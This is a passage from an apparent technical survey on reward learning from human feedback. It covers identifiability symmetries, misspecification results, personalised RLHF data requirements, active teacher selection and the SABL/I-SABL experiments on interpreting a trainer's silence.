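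*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) also describes an ambiguity that arises when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an action leads to one of two places with equal probability. Rewards of 10 and 0 for the two places have the same average as rewards of 5 and 5, so both lead to the same choices. This accounts for the earlier example from Ramachandran and Amir, in which a high reward at any of three states would explain why someone kept taking the same action.

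They prove that potential shaping and these changes to chance outcomes are the only ambiguities left if the demonstrator follows the standard noisy model with a known β and can reach every state. Neither changes how behaviours rank as long as the environment and the discount rate stay the same. In a new environment they can matter a great deal. If the first place now comes up 90% of the time, the action is worth 9 under one reward function and 5 under the other. Skalse and colleagues show that for any action whose outcome probabilities have changed, the old demonstrations are compatible with almost any average reward. This result applies only when reward depends on where an action leads, as well as on the situation and the action.

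Mistakes can make a reward function easier to identify. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 10, or of 0, 9 and 10. Someone who never makes a mistake ranks them the same way in both cases, but someone who follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 prefers the middle outcome to the worst one 73% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second. If a machine has to choose between the middle outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst, which has an average reward of 5, it should take the chance in the first case and the middle outcome in the second. However, the learner can infer how far apart the rewards are from the frequency of mistakes only if it has the right formula for mistakes and sees each comparison many times.

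### Why simplicity doesn't settle the matter

The examples so far involve narrow families of styles, such as linear scoring rules. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, allow any rule for turning a person's wants into actions. They call this rule a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and produces behaviour p(R), and it includes all of the person's biases, habits and mistakes. The learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and has to work out both p and R.

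Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function fits every behaviour. To prove it, they choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. A learner with no assumptions about planners therefore learns nothing about what the person wants. They also use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a machine then does, its shortfall from the best possible outcome under some reward function is at least half the worst shortfall any machine could have.

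Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then construct three absurd explanations that are nearly as simple as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
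- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the person in fact does, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly that, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so the simplest explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest program that generates it. Each of the absurd explanations is that program plus a few extra lines, so a preference for simplicity penalizes them only slightly.

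The reversal symmetry also applies here. If a planner p and a reward R explain the behaviour, so do the reward −R and a planner that flips the sign of any reward before using p. Two minus signs add very little to a program, so a reasonable theory of someone's wants and its opposite are about equally simple. This assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character and all others are very long. Counting running time as well as length doesn't distinguish the two theories either, at least if the planner can take the reward function as code.

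Armstrong and Mindermann have weaker support for their claim that a preference for simplicity would favour an absurd explanation over the sensible one. The claim requires the sensible explanation to be noticeably longer, which they present as a conjecture. In its favour, they note that a sensible explanation must include many details of human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also note that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational.

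Critics reply that this shows the sensible account is complicated, but not that it's more complicated than the shortest program for human behaviour, which must also be very long. They also argue that the same reasoning would undermine physics, where "everything happens exactly as it happened" is an absurd law that fits all the evidence. If physicists can use simplicity to find real laws, it might also be possible to use it to find what people really want.

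The objection to the conjecture is a good one, but it does not help with reversal. Even if simplicity led a learner to the sensible explanation, the opposite explanation would be nearly as simple, and acting on it would be disastrous. A single piece of outside information, such as the fact that people usually avoid pain, could decide between the two. Ruling out the absurd explanations takes more than that. Armstrong and Mindermann consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated, but point out that an explanation could meet this requirement by combining one absurd account for half of all situations with another for the rest.

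People regularly work out what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions" about which wants are reasonable and which mistakes are understandable, and suggest giving machines a small set of them. They also consider examining how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. Alice may want to win and judge from the cards that Bob's hand is weak, or may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from Bob's confidence that the hand is strong. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If we could see that Alice's reasoning used only the cards, we could tell that the goal was to win, but we would first need to know which parts of that reasoning represented the cards.

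The theorem doesn't prevent a system from learning reward and style together. The model of silence, for instance, describes style with only three numbers and rules out the absurd explanations by assuming that a trainer's response depends only on whether the action seems right. But the designers chose this restriction, and the trainer's signals can't show that they were right to exclude everything else.

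### Which wrong assumptions do harm

No simple model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters how wrong a learner can be about a person's style and still find a useful reward function. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for a learner that has unlimited data and assumes the standard noisy model of choice. They ask whether the learned reward is sure to have the same best behaviour as the true one, and whether it is sure to rank all possible behaviours in the same order.

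| What the learner gets wrong | Same best behaviour? | Same ranking of all behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| The value of β | Yes | Yes |
| The pattern of mistakes, if the best action is still the most likely one in every situation | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| The discount rate | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| How the person's actions affect the environment | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The first row follows from the scale symmetry. If a learner assumes β = 1 for someone whose β is 0.5, it infers rewards that are half their true size but in the right order. This holds only if β is the same throughout the task. If a person is careful in some situations and careless in others, the learner may misjudge how much is at stake in each, but it will still find the best behaviour as long as the best action is the most likely one in every situation.

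A learner that assumes users choose perfectly has no such protection. Skalse and Abate prove that it tolerates no errors in its model of the user. Because it treats every action as optimal, a single habitual mistake leads it to a reward function under which the mistake is correct.

The results for the discount rate are more surprising, since designers often choose that number for convenience and estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. The 2022 paper left open whether a small error in the discount rate causes only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that the error in the reward can be large. They measure it with a distance between reward functions that is 0 when both rank all behaviour the same way and 1 when the rankings are opposite. If the learner's discount rate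 is even slightly wrong, the distance between the learned reward and the true one cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

This can happen in the walk from the garden to the house. With the reward in the last column of that table, going to the door and into the house is worth 900 − 0.9 × 990 = 9 at a discount rate of 0.9, and staying in the garden forever is worth 0. At a rate of 0.91, going in is worth 900 − 0.91 × 990 = −0.9, so staying is better. A learner that assumes a rate of 0.9 treats all three columns as interchangeable, but they aren't for someone whose rate is 0.91.

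The theorem covers the worst case over all reward functions, including ones with enormous terms that cancel. For example, a function could give a huge reward for reaching one's own front door and an equally huge penalty for walking through it, though few people have such preferences. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding such functions might avoid the problem, but one would then have to be sure that the true reward function had not been excluded.

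They also prove that tiny differences in observed behaviour can correspond to almost completely opposite rewards. The simplest case is a person who barely prefers one option to the other. At β = 1, a reward difference of 0.004 gives a choice probability of 50.1%, and the opposite difference gives 49.9%. The distance between reward functions ignores their size, so it treats these two as totally opposed, even though getting such a person's preference wrong would do very little harm. This makes the result less alarming than it sounds, but small rewards aren't the whole explanation, because the theorem also holds for reward functions of a fixed overall size.

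Experimental results are less extreme. Skalse and Abate report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that Chan and colleagues tested a range of models of human bias in 2021. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but improving the model reduced the error. An imperfect model of someone's style can therefore be worth improving, even without a guarantee.

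### Assumptions that separate style from reward

The three symmetries cause no trouble when an experimenter sets the goal, as in the teaching studies. If users share a goal that the learner doesn't know, the learner needs only one sign, one unit and one zero point for the whole group, rather than a set for each user. It can tell that two raters use a scale in opposite directions, but to know which of them has it backwards, it needs a further assumption, such as that most people use the scale correctly.

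The danger is that people may not share the goal. Liu and colleagues allow β to be negative, to represent annotators who tend to choose the worse answer. Suppose most annotators like long answers and one age group sincerely prefers short ones. The model could fit this group with a negative β, and each vote the group casts for a short answer would then count as evidence for long ones.

Comparing several users' scores for the same items can partly show whether the users differ in style or in reward. If everyone has the same reward function and differs only in offset and slope, any three items must be spaced in the same proportions on everyone's scale. One user might give 50, 60 and 70, and another 10, 50 and 90, but both put the middle item halfway between the other two. A user who gives 50, 68 and 70 either stretches the scale unevenly or has different tastes. If a user puts the items in a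 different order, no consistent style that gives higher scores to better items can explain it, so the user either has different tastes or was careless. The card-game teachers who disagreed about partial credit would fail this check.

Shared items also put people on a common scale, but only if the overlaps connect everyone. Two groups of raters with no items in common could each have their own unit and zero point, and more ratings within each group would not reveal the difference. Without noise, two shared items with different rewards are enough to connect the groups. When tastes differ, a designer can still compare users' average scores if each user rates a random sample and people are about equally satisfied overall. Products rarely meet these conditions. People pick films they expect to enjoy, so a high average may mean that a user is generous, easily pleased or good at picking films.

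An anchor is a signal or item whose meaning or value the learner knows in advance. If a rater gives 50 to an item with a known reward of 0 and 70 to one with a known reward of 1, then a = 50 and b = 20, and the learner can interpret all of that rater's other scores. Knowing that one item is clearly better than another is enough to rule out reversal. The environment may also supply an anchor. If a robot stands at the junction of a T-shaped corridor and the goal is at the end of one of the two arms, walking down the stem is wrong in either case, so the signal that follows probably means "wrong".

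Anchors fail when people don't value them as the designers expect. An answer chosen as an example of excellence may seem long-winded to some users, and the learner would infer that they are strict raters. Users may also recognise a test item and judge it more carefully than usual. Even the assumption that a thumbs-up means approval can fail if someone uses it sarcastically or to end a conversation politely.

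Designers often assume that a person's style stays constant across different kinds of content. Suppose Ben gives a thumbs-up to 80% of recipes and 30% of answers about tax. If his threshold is the same for both, he likes the recipes more. Without that assumption, the offset symmetry applies to each topic separately, and the tax answers might be just as good. Even with a constant threshold, we can infer only the difference between the topics, not Ben's overall satisfaction. The assumption could also be wrong, since Ben might set a higher standard for tax answers because errors there cost money. Styles can also change as the learner improves.

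A second kind of feedback can help if it is ambiguous in different ways. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave fewer possibilities than either one alone if each can rule out something the other can't. It would help to ask Ben whether a given answer is better than no answer. If Ben says yes for the 30 answers that Ana clicked on and Ben didn't, Ben likes them but clicks less often.

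Combining demonstrations with comparisons doesn't remove the ambiguities they share. Both depend on β times the reward, so if β is unknown, the reward's scale is too. Skalse and colleagues find that most common sources have similar ambiguities within a single environment, and suggest collecting data from several environments. This can reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that it may not help when the planner is unknown, because the data would still fit a person who has the opposite reward and chooses actions that minimize it.

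People also differ in how they use each new kind of feedback. Park and colleagues consider asking people to divide 100% among several answers according to how much they like each one, which avoids assuming a formula that links rewards to choices. But a cautious person may write 60 and 40 where an emphatic one writes 90 and 10. Two kinds of feedback may also measure different things. For example, news readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked.

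Response times could help with the scale symmetry, because people tend to decide quickly when one option is much better. In the drift–diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick choices between two options, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. Let v be the average speed at which evidence builds up in favour of the better option, which depends on the reward difference, and let h be the height of the threshold. In suitable units,

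P(better option) = σ(2hv)

average decision time = (h / v) × tanh(hv)

A person with v = 1 and h = 0.5 and another with v = 0.5 and h = 1 both choose the better option 73% of the time, but the first takes 0.23 units of time on average and the second takes 0.92. A learner can infer only the product of h and v from choices alone. If it also has the response times, it can infer h and v separately, and so tell a cautious person who sees a small difference between the options from a hasty one who sees a large difference.

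The learner still has to assume that the same reward difference produces the same v in everyone. Someone who is tired or reading in a second language may gather evidence more slowly but care just as much about the outcome. The model also covers only the time spent deciding, whereas the recorded time for long chatbot answers may be mostly reading and may include breaks.

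## How much data each user must supply

A model can be identifiable and still need more feedback than any user will give. Developers at Google rated about 0.6% of their coding assistant's turns. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 670 turns to supply four ratings and 6,000 turns to supply 36. The number of ratings needed depends on what the system has to learn about each person. Picking one of a few feedback styles takes very little data, estimating how generously someone scores takes more, and learning a whole reward function from one person's feedback can take thousands of labels.

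### Choosing a style from a short list

Suppose a trainer is either reward-focused (μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9) or punishment-focused (μ₊ = 0.9, μ₋ = 0.1), with an error rate of ε = 0.05, and the learner initially assigns equal probability to both styles. After an action already known to be correct, a reward is 9 times as likely from a reward-focused trainer as from a punishment-focused one. Silence is about 6 times as likely from a punishment-focused trainer, and punishment, though rare, is 9 times as likely.

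The odds multiply from one action to the next, so it is easier to add up their logarithms. If the trainer is in fact reward-focused, the average evidence from one known-correct action is

0.855 ln(0.855 / 0.095) + 0.14 ln(0.14 / 0.86) + 0.005 ln(0.005 / 0.045) ≈ 1.61

in units called nats. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, so about three such actions are enough on average. A punishment-focused trainer provides 1.45 nats per action, which again means about three. Luck matters with so few signals. A reward-focused trainer gives three rewards in a row 63% of the time, which takes the odds to 729 to 1, but two rewards and a silence leave them at only 13 to 1.

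To identify a trainer's style, the learner first has to know that an action is correct. Loftin and colleagues point out that it can learn this from explicit feedback, which carries the same weight under both styles. In the dog-and-rat task, one reward raises the probability that a direction is correct from 25% to 86%, and a second raises it to 99%. The rat can appear in 12 places, but the learner needs to identify the trainer's style only once because it is the same for all of them.

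Without such an anchor, the amount of feedback needed can rise steeply. Suppose the dog keeps running left and the learner doesn't know whether left is correct. A reward-focused trainer stays silent 86% of the time if left is wrong, and so does a punishment-focused trainer if left is right. The two cases differ only in the rare explicit signals, which provide 0.037 nats per action on average, so reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes about 120 repetitions. If ε is 0.1 instead of 0.05, the two cases produce every signal with the same probability, and no number of repetitions is enough. The learner can tell them apart by trying the other directions, since a reward-focused trainer will respond mostly to one of the four directions and a punishment-focused trainer mostly to three.

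Adding more possible styles requires little extra data if the styles are clearly different. Going from two equally likely styles to 100 only doubles the evidence needed to reach 99 to 1 odds in favor of the right one. Similar styles are much harder to tell apart. Distinguishing a trainer who stays silent after 49% of wrong actions from one who stays silent after 51% would take about 5,700 actions known to be wrong. The learner can stop long before that, because silence from either trainer means almost the same thing.

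### Combining a user's data with everyone else's

Many aspects of style, such as how generously people score, vary continuously. Suppose users rate answers out of 100, and their offsets vary around the population average with variance t². Each user's scores for equally good answers also vary between occasions, with variance s². A new user scores n anchor items, and because the rewards of those items are known, the learner can estimate the user's offset from each score.

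The average of these n estimates has an error variance of s²/n. The population average, which ignores the user's scores, has an error variance of t². A mixture that puts weight w on the user's own average and 1 − w on the population average has an expected squared error of

w² s²/n + (1 − w)² t²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = n / (n + s²/t²)

Statisticians call this partial pooling. The table shows an example where offsets typically differ by 5 points between users and individual scores vary by 10, so s²/t² = 4.

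| Scores from the user | Weight on the user's own average | Typical error, population average only | Typical error, own average only | Typical error, weighted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With fewer than four scores, a system that relies only on the user's own data does worse than one that treats everybody alike. Partial pooling avoids this, but it requires values for s² and t². The learner can estimate these from other users only if some of them have given several scores each. If everyone has given just one, it can estimate the total variation, s² + t², but not how much of it comes from differences between people.

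The formula gives the lowest average error across users, but its estimates are less accurate than average for people with unusual styles. The learner estimates a typical style well from the start, but if someone scores 20 points more generously than most people, it will on average estimate a difference of 10 points after four scores and 18 after 36.

### Learning a personal reward function

A reward function has many more parameters than a feedback style. Reward models usually score an answer by taking a weighted sum of features that a language model computes from it. LLaMA 7B computes 4,096 features, according to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If each user had a separate weight for every feature, the system would need to estimate 4,096 weights from that user's feedback alone.

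Park and colleagues reduce this number by assuming that people care to different degrees about the same, smaller set of qualities. All users share a function that turns the original d features into k new ones, and each user has only k personal weights. If the shared function is linear, it has dk parameters. With d = 4,096, k = 10 and 1,000 users, that is about 41 shared parameters per user plus 10 personal ones. With only ten users, there would be 4,096 shared parameters per user, so sharing the function would save nothing.

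Their main theorem bounds how much expected reward a user loses because the system has learned from limited data. Apart from a term that the analyst can make as small as desired, it has the form

loss ≤ C √( a k L / (N n) + b (k + ln(N/δ)) / n )

Here N users each supply n comparisons, L measures the complexity of the reward functions under consideration, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C is larger when the comparisons don't cover the kinds of answer that the best policy would give, and a and b depend on the formula that links rewards to choices.

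The term with N n in the denominator comes mostly from learning the shared features, and a comparison from any user reduces it. The term with n alone comes from learning one user's weights, and only that user's comparisons reduce it. It includes ln(N/δ) because the guarantee covers every user at once. This factor grows slowly with the number of users, from about 10 for 1,000 users to 17 for a million at δ = 0.05.

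Adding users can't remove the need for data from each one. Park and colleagues prove that in some problems every method's loss is at least proportional to √(k/n), where n is the number of comparisons per user, so halving this minimum takes four times as many. Their upper bound for linear features is larger by a factor of √k. For k = 10, the number of comparisons needed is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten, even ignoring constants.

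The theorem also rests on four assumptions:

- Every user's reward is a weighted sum of the same k features.
- Users' weights vary in all k directions.
- Two feature functions that predict nearly the same rewards for such a varied group are nearly the same, apart from a rotation.
- There are enough comparisons for averages in the sample to be close to the true averages.

The training group must include users with varied preferences. If everyone in it dislikes jargon to the same degree, the learner can fit their feedback without a separate feature for jargon. If a later user likes jargon, there may then be no combination of weights that expresses that preference.

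*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that everyone fits the shared features exactly. It adjusts a d₁ × d₂ matrix inside the reward model for each user, and the adjustment is the product of a shared d₁ × k matrix and a personal k × d₂ matrix. The paper's bound includes an error for each user that depends on how far their true reward is from anything the shared matrix can express. More comparisons don't remove this error, so people with unusual tastes again do worst. Sharing also reduces the number of parameters per user by less than in Park and colleagues' model. With d₁ = d₂ = 4,096 and k = 8, two personal matrices would contain 65,536 parameters per user, and sharing one still leaves 32,768.

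A designer can also divide users into clusters and learn one reward function for each. Park and colleagues' bound for this method has one part that grows with the number of clusters, because there are more reward functions to learn, and another that grows with how much users differ from the rest of their cluster. Assigning a newcomer to an existing cluster may take only a few labels, since it is like choosing a style from a short list. The newcomer then gets the cluster's reward function, even where their own preferences differ from it.

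### More labels or more people

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* considers how to spend a fixed budget for training data. It bounds the difference between a model's average error on the training data and its average error over the whole population. With m raters who each label n examples, and enough raters, the bound is close to

√( 2 ln(2/δ) × (A/n + B) / m )

where A is how much the error varies from example to example for the same user, and B is how much the average error varies between users. More labels from the same raters reduce A/n but leave B/m untouched.

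Suppose A is four times B and the budget is 10,000 labels. If 10,000 people label one example each, the bound is about 4.6 times smaller than if 100 people label 100 each. Unlimited further labels from those 100 people would reduce the larger bound by only 2%. The paper therefore suggests using as many raters as possible, ideally with one label each.

That advice is for predicting performance across a population, and a designer who wants to personalise shouldn't follow it exactly. One comparison from each rater gives very little information about any rater's k weights, and it isn't enough to separate noise within a person from differences between people. A sensible compromise is a large group of raters who each give several labels. According to the paper, if users all want the same thing, a model that distinguishes between them generally needs more data and has no benefit.

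### From a bound to a number of labels

These bounds are more useful for showing how data requirements grow than for predicting how many labels a product will need. In Park and colleagues' theorem, for example, the constant b for the logistic choice formula is about 70 if rewards range from −1 to 1, but about 485 million if they range from −5 to 5. A person comparing two answers whose rewards differ by 10 would choose the worse one only once in about 22,000 comparisons, so such comparisons reveal almost nothing about the exact size of the difference. The theorem must allow for every comparison being like this, but many real ones are much closer.

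A developer can better estimate how many labels each user must supply by collecting extra labels from a sample of users, holding back some of each user's labels, and measuring how well the system predicts them from 5, 10, 20 and 40 of that user's other labels. This estimate may still be too low, because people who agree to give extra labels may be more careful than those who don't.

### Choosing whom to ask and what to ask

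A system can reduce the amount of feedback it needs by asking for the most informative feedback. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) show in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a less reliable person can be more informative than the most reliable one, because how often someone makes mistakes reveals how far apart two rewards are. Suppose the difference is either 0.5 or 2. Someone with β = 50 would choose the better answer practically every time in both cases, but between 20 and 30 comparisons by someone with β = 1 would usually be enough to tell which difference is correct.

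Barnett and colleagues' algorithm calculates which teacher's answer is likely to improve the reward estimate most, and asks that teacher. In simulations with 21 teachers who compared restaurants, this produced more accurate estimates than always asking the most reliable teacher or picking one at random. The algorithm tended to ask reliable teachers first, to learn which features were good or bad, and then less reliable ones, to learn how much the features mattered. This strategy requires knowing every teacher's β in advance, because of the scale symmetry.

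*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that also decides when to ask for feedback. At each step, it either acts on its current estimate or gives up some reward to question a teacher. In one simulated task, it recommended conferences to a student and could ask three professors which kinds of paper were most relevant. It earned more reward than systems that gathered feedback for a fixed period and then stopped. However, those systems could question only the middle professor, whose β was 0.01. If two kinds of paper had relevance scores of 8 and 1, that professor would choose the more relevant kind just 52% of the time, so some of the advantage may have come from access to a better teacher.

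Freedman and colleagues also derive limits on the number of questions needed, based on the accuracy of the worst teacher on the hardest comparison. They say the limits are informative only when this accuracy is above 50%, but one of the three professors answers at random, so it is 50%. The algorithm can avoid that professor, but the formula doesn't account for this.

Both studies assume that the teachers share a reward function. When tastes differ, asking someone else can improve estimates of the shared features or the population average, but it can't reveal what Ana wants. The system can still choose better questions for Ana. In the statistical survey, the information a comparison provides about a single weight is p(1 − p)x², where x is the difference in the feature between the two answers and p is the probability of choosing one of them. Ana's weight might be, for example, 1 unit of reward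 for every 100 words an answer leaves out.

| Difference in length | Chance that Ana picks the shorter answer | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 62% | 0.06 |
| 240 words | 92% | 0.44 |
| 600 words | 99.8% | 0.09 |

One comparison between responses that differ by 240 words gives about as much information as seven comparisons at a difference of 50 words or five at 600. But the best difference depends on the weight the learner is estimating. For a user who cares a quarter as much about length, it would be 960 words. The learner therefore has to start from a guess, such as the population average, and adjust its questions as the answers come in.

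### New users and changing users

A new user has given no feedback, so partial pooling starts from the population average. If the system already has good shared features, it can keep them fixed and learn only the newcomer's k weights. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* tested this with 500 simulated newcomers, each of whom liked or disliked 13 properties of an answer, such as its length. After ten comparisons, the system correctly predicted about 70% of their choices. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 of the 8,192 possible kinds of user, so the system made useful predictions before it could have known exactly what a newcomer liked. The simulated users never made mistakes, so real people would probably have to answer more questions.

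Another option is to give a newcomer's comparisons to a trained model as examples in its input, without changing the model's parameters. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that a simple model of this kind can remain wrong about some users even with unlimited comparisons. Their model averages the comparisons and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix, but the average doesn't rise in proportion to the strength of a preference. With one feature, for example, a model that correctly predicts 73% for a mild preference would predict 88% for a strong one whose true figure is 95%. They conclude that adapting to new users from comparisons alone is fundamentally impossible, so they add response times. But the proof covers only a one-layer model with a restricted form, and under the paper's own assumptions, ordinary logistic regression could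 recover the user's weights from the same comparisons.

The calculations so far treat old and new feedback as equally useful. Sun and colleagues note that people's preferences can change as they gain experience or adopt new goals, but don't measure how quickly. Feedback styles can change too. In the scoring example, suppose a user's offset drifts by about 1 point between one score and the next, while the variation across users stays at 5 points. The learner should then halve a score's weight for about every seven newer scores. Even with unlimited scores, its typical error would level off at about 2.8 points, the same error it would reach after nine scores from a user whose style never changed.

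A user whose style changes over time has to keep giving feedback just to maintain the same accuracy. People who rarely give feedback are at a further disadvantage because their style has more time to change between scores. If styles change suddenly, for example after a redesign of the rating screen, the old scores may mislead the learner, and it may do better to treat everyone as a new user.

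## Experiments in which a learner works out what a trainer's signals mean

A learner that has to infer a trainer's style as well as the task could learn the task more slowly, because it has more to find out. The size of any slowdown depends on how much the learner doesn't know at the start. In the simplest experiments, it knows that a reward means approval and only has to work out what silence means. In harder ones, it receives words, gestures or brain signals without knowing which mean "right" and which mean "wrong".

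### Learning what silence means

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) introduced two algorithms for the dog-and-rat task. The first, strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), has to assume the trainer's feedback style in advance. For each of the 12 places where the rat can appear, SABL keeps a probability for each direction that the trainer wants the dog to run that way. The dog runs in the most probable direction, and SABL uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities after the trainer responds or stays silent. If the trainer sends several signals after one action, only the last one counts, so a trainer who hits the wrong key can correct it immediately.

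The second algorithm, I-SABL (the I stands for "inferring"), treats the two silence rates, μ₊ and μ₋, as unknown. At first it considers every pair of values between 0 and 1 equally likely. It then faces a circular problem, because it needs the trainer's style to interpret silence and needs to know which actions were right to estimate the style. I-SABL uses expectation maximisation, a standard statistical method for such problems:

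1. Guess the correct direction for each place.
2. Weight every possible style by how well it would explain the whole record of signals if the guess were true.
3. With those weights, choose the direction for each place that best explains the signals.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the directions stop changing.

Loftin and colleagues show that step 3 comes down to a simple score for each direction. Divided through by the weight on explicit signals, it is

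score = rewards − punishments + w × silences

w = average of ln( P(silence after a right action) / P(silence after a wrong action) ) / ln( (1 − ε) / ε )

The counts include only the times the dog ran in that direction when the rat appeared in that place. The average is over all possible styles, with the weights from step 2.

For the rewarding trainer described earlier, with silence rates of 0.1 and 0.9 and an error rate of 0.05, w is −0.62, so each silence counts against a direction about three fifths as much as a punishment would. For the punishing trainer, w is +0.62. Before any feedback, w is 0 and I-SABL ignores silence, because the styles in which silence suggests a right action cancel out those in which it suggests a wrong one. If the trainer then gives nine rewards and one silence after ten actions that seem right, and one punishment and nine silences after ten that seem wrong, w falls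 to between −0.5 and −0.6. Because w is the same for all 12 places, the trainer's response to rats from the left helps the learner interpret silence about rats from above.

### Two studies with human trainers

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two learners that treated feedback as numbers. Both counted a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1, added up all the signals after each action, and chose the direction with the highest average. One ignored silent episodes, like the TAMER program that people taught to play Tetris. The other counted silence as 0, like COBOT, a chat-room agent from 2001. Counting silence as 0 can undo earlier lessons. For example, seven silences after three rewards lower an action's average from 1 to 0.3.

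SABL learned the correct direction for all 12 places in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the learner that ignored silence and 19% for the one that counted it as 0. This advantage must have come from how SABL used explicit signals rather than from knowledge of the trainers' styles, because in this study SABL assumed equal silence rates and so ignored silence too. For example, if a trainer presses the reward key five times after a wrong move, the other two learners add 5 to that move's total and need five single punishments to cancel it. SABL counts the five presses as one reward, which one punishment cancels.

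The second study does test whether inferring style helps, because it compared I-SABL with the same version of SABL. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two learned the first three quarters of the task at about the same speed, and I-SABL's advantage appeared only near the end. Loftin and colleagues expected this pattern because I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can infer what a trainer's silence means.

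SABL's success rate fell from 53% in the first study to 23% in the second. The researchers attribute the fall to the larger share of experienced dog trainers, who tended to leave mistakes unpunished and so gave SABL less to learn from. I-SABL's 50% in the second study therefore doesn't show that it was worse than SABL was in the first. The fall also suggests that the benefit of inferring style depends on the trainers. I-SABL would probably have had a smaller advantage with people like the Mechanical Turk workers, most of whom gave feedback on both right and wrong actions.

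These percentages leave out abandoned sessions, and many volunteers never finished training a dog. The instructions told participants to end a session when the dog had learned the task well enough or seemed unable to learn any more, so the results include some failures. If people gave up because their dog learned slowly, the missing sessions would mostly be poor ones from the slower algorithms, and the true differences between algorithms could be larger. But people may also have left for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The statistical tests also treat sessions as independent, although many people trained more than one dog.

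Loftin and colleagues estimate that volunteers gave the wrong explicit signal 8.5% of the time, and one group of Mechanical Turk workers 3.4% of the time. One volunteer reported mixing up the buttons at first, and another had trouble with timing. The model handles wrong buttons better than late signals. Pressing the wrong button is close to the random error that ε describes, but a late signal is applied to whatever the dog does next, and a trainer who is always late will repeat the same kind of error.

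### The cost of assuming the wrong style

Loftin and colleagues also tested the algorithms with simulated trainers on a 15-by-15 grid. The learner had to find out which of 48 squares was the goal and whether to avoid each of two kinds of obstacle, which made 192 possible tasks. I-SABL allowed for three training styles: balanced, reward-focused and punishment-focused. SABL assumed one of the three throughout. The table gives the average number of steps before the true task became the learner's best guess.

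| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed in most runs |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Failed in most runs | 51 |

For the first two trainers, I-SABL, which infers the trainer's style, learned about as fast as SABL did with the correct style assumed. I-SABL seems slower for the third, but the difference could be due to chance, since the margins of error were about 25 steps for I-SABL and 18 for SABL. Ignoring silence more than doubled the learning time for trainers who weren't balanced. Assuming the opposite style usually prevented the learner from finding the task.

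I-SABL learned much of the task from the trainer's silence when the trainer was punishment-focused. It needed only 15 explicit signals on average from this trainer, compared with 54 from the reward-focused one. As I-SABL improved, the punishment-focused trainer had fewer mistakes to punish and was silent more often, which I-SABL could correctly interpret as approval.

These simulations favour I-SABL, because the trainers followed the same feedback model as the algorithm and their style was always among those it considered. Real trainers can change style partway through a session. One volunteer rewarded every success at first, then rewarded successes at random once the dog had improved, and ignored mistakes throughout. This person's silence was therefore evidence of a mistake at first, but much weaker evidence later. I-SABL can't follow such a change because it estimates a single pair of silence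 rates for the whole session.

### Trainers who accept near misses

SABL and I-SABL also assume that each situation has one right action and that all others are equally wrong. The card-game teachers who gave partial credit broke this rule, and so would anyone who isn't sure what the best action is. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, therefore let the chance of a reward fall gradually as an action moves away from the one the trainer prefers:

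P(reward) = m exp(−d² / 2σ²)

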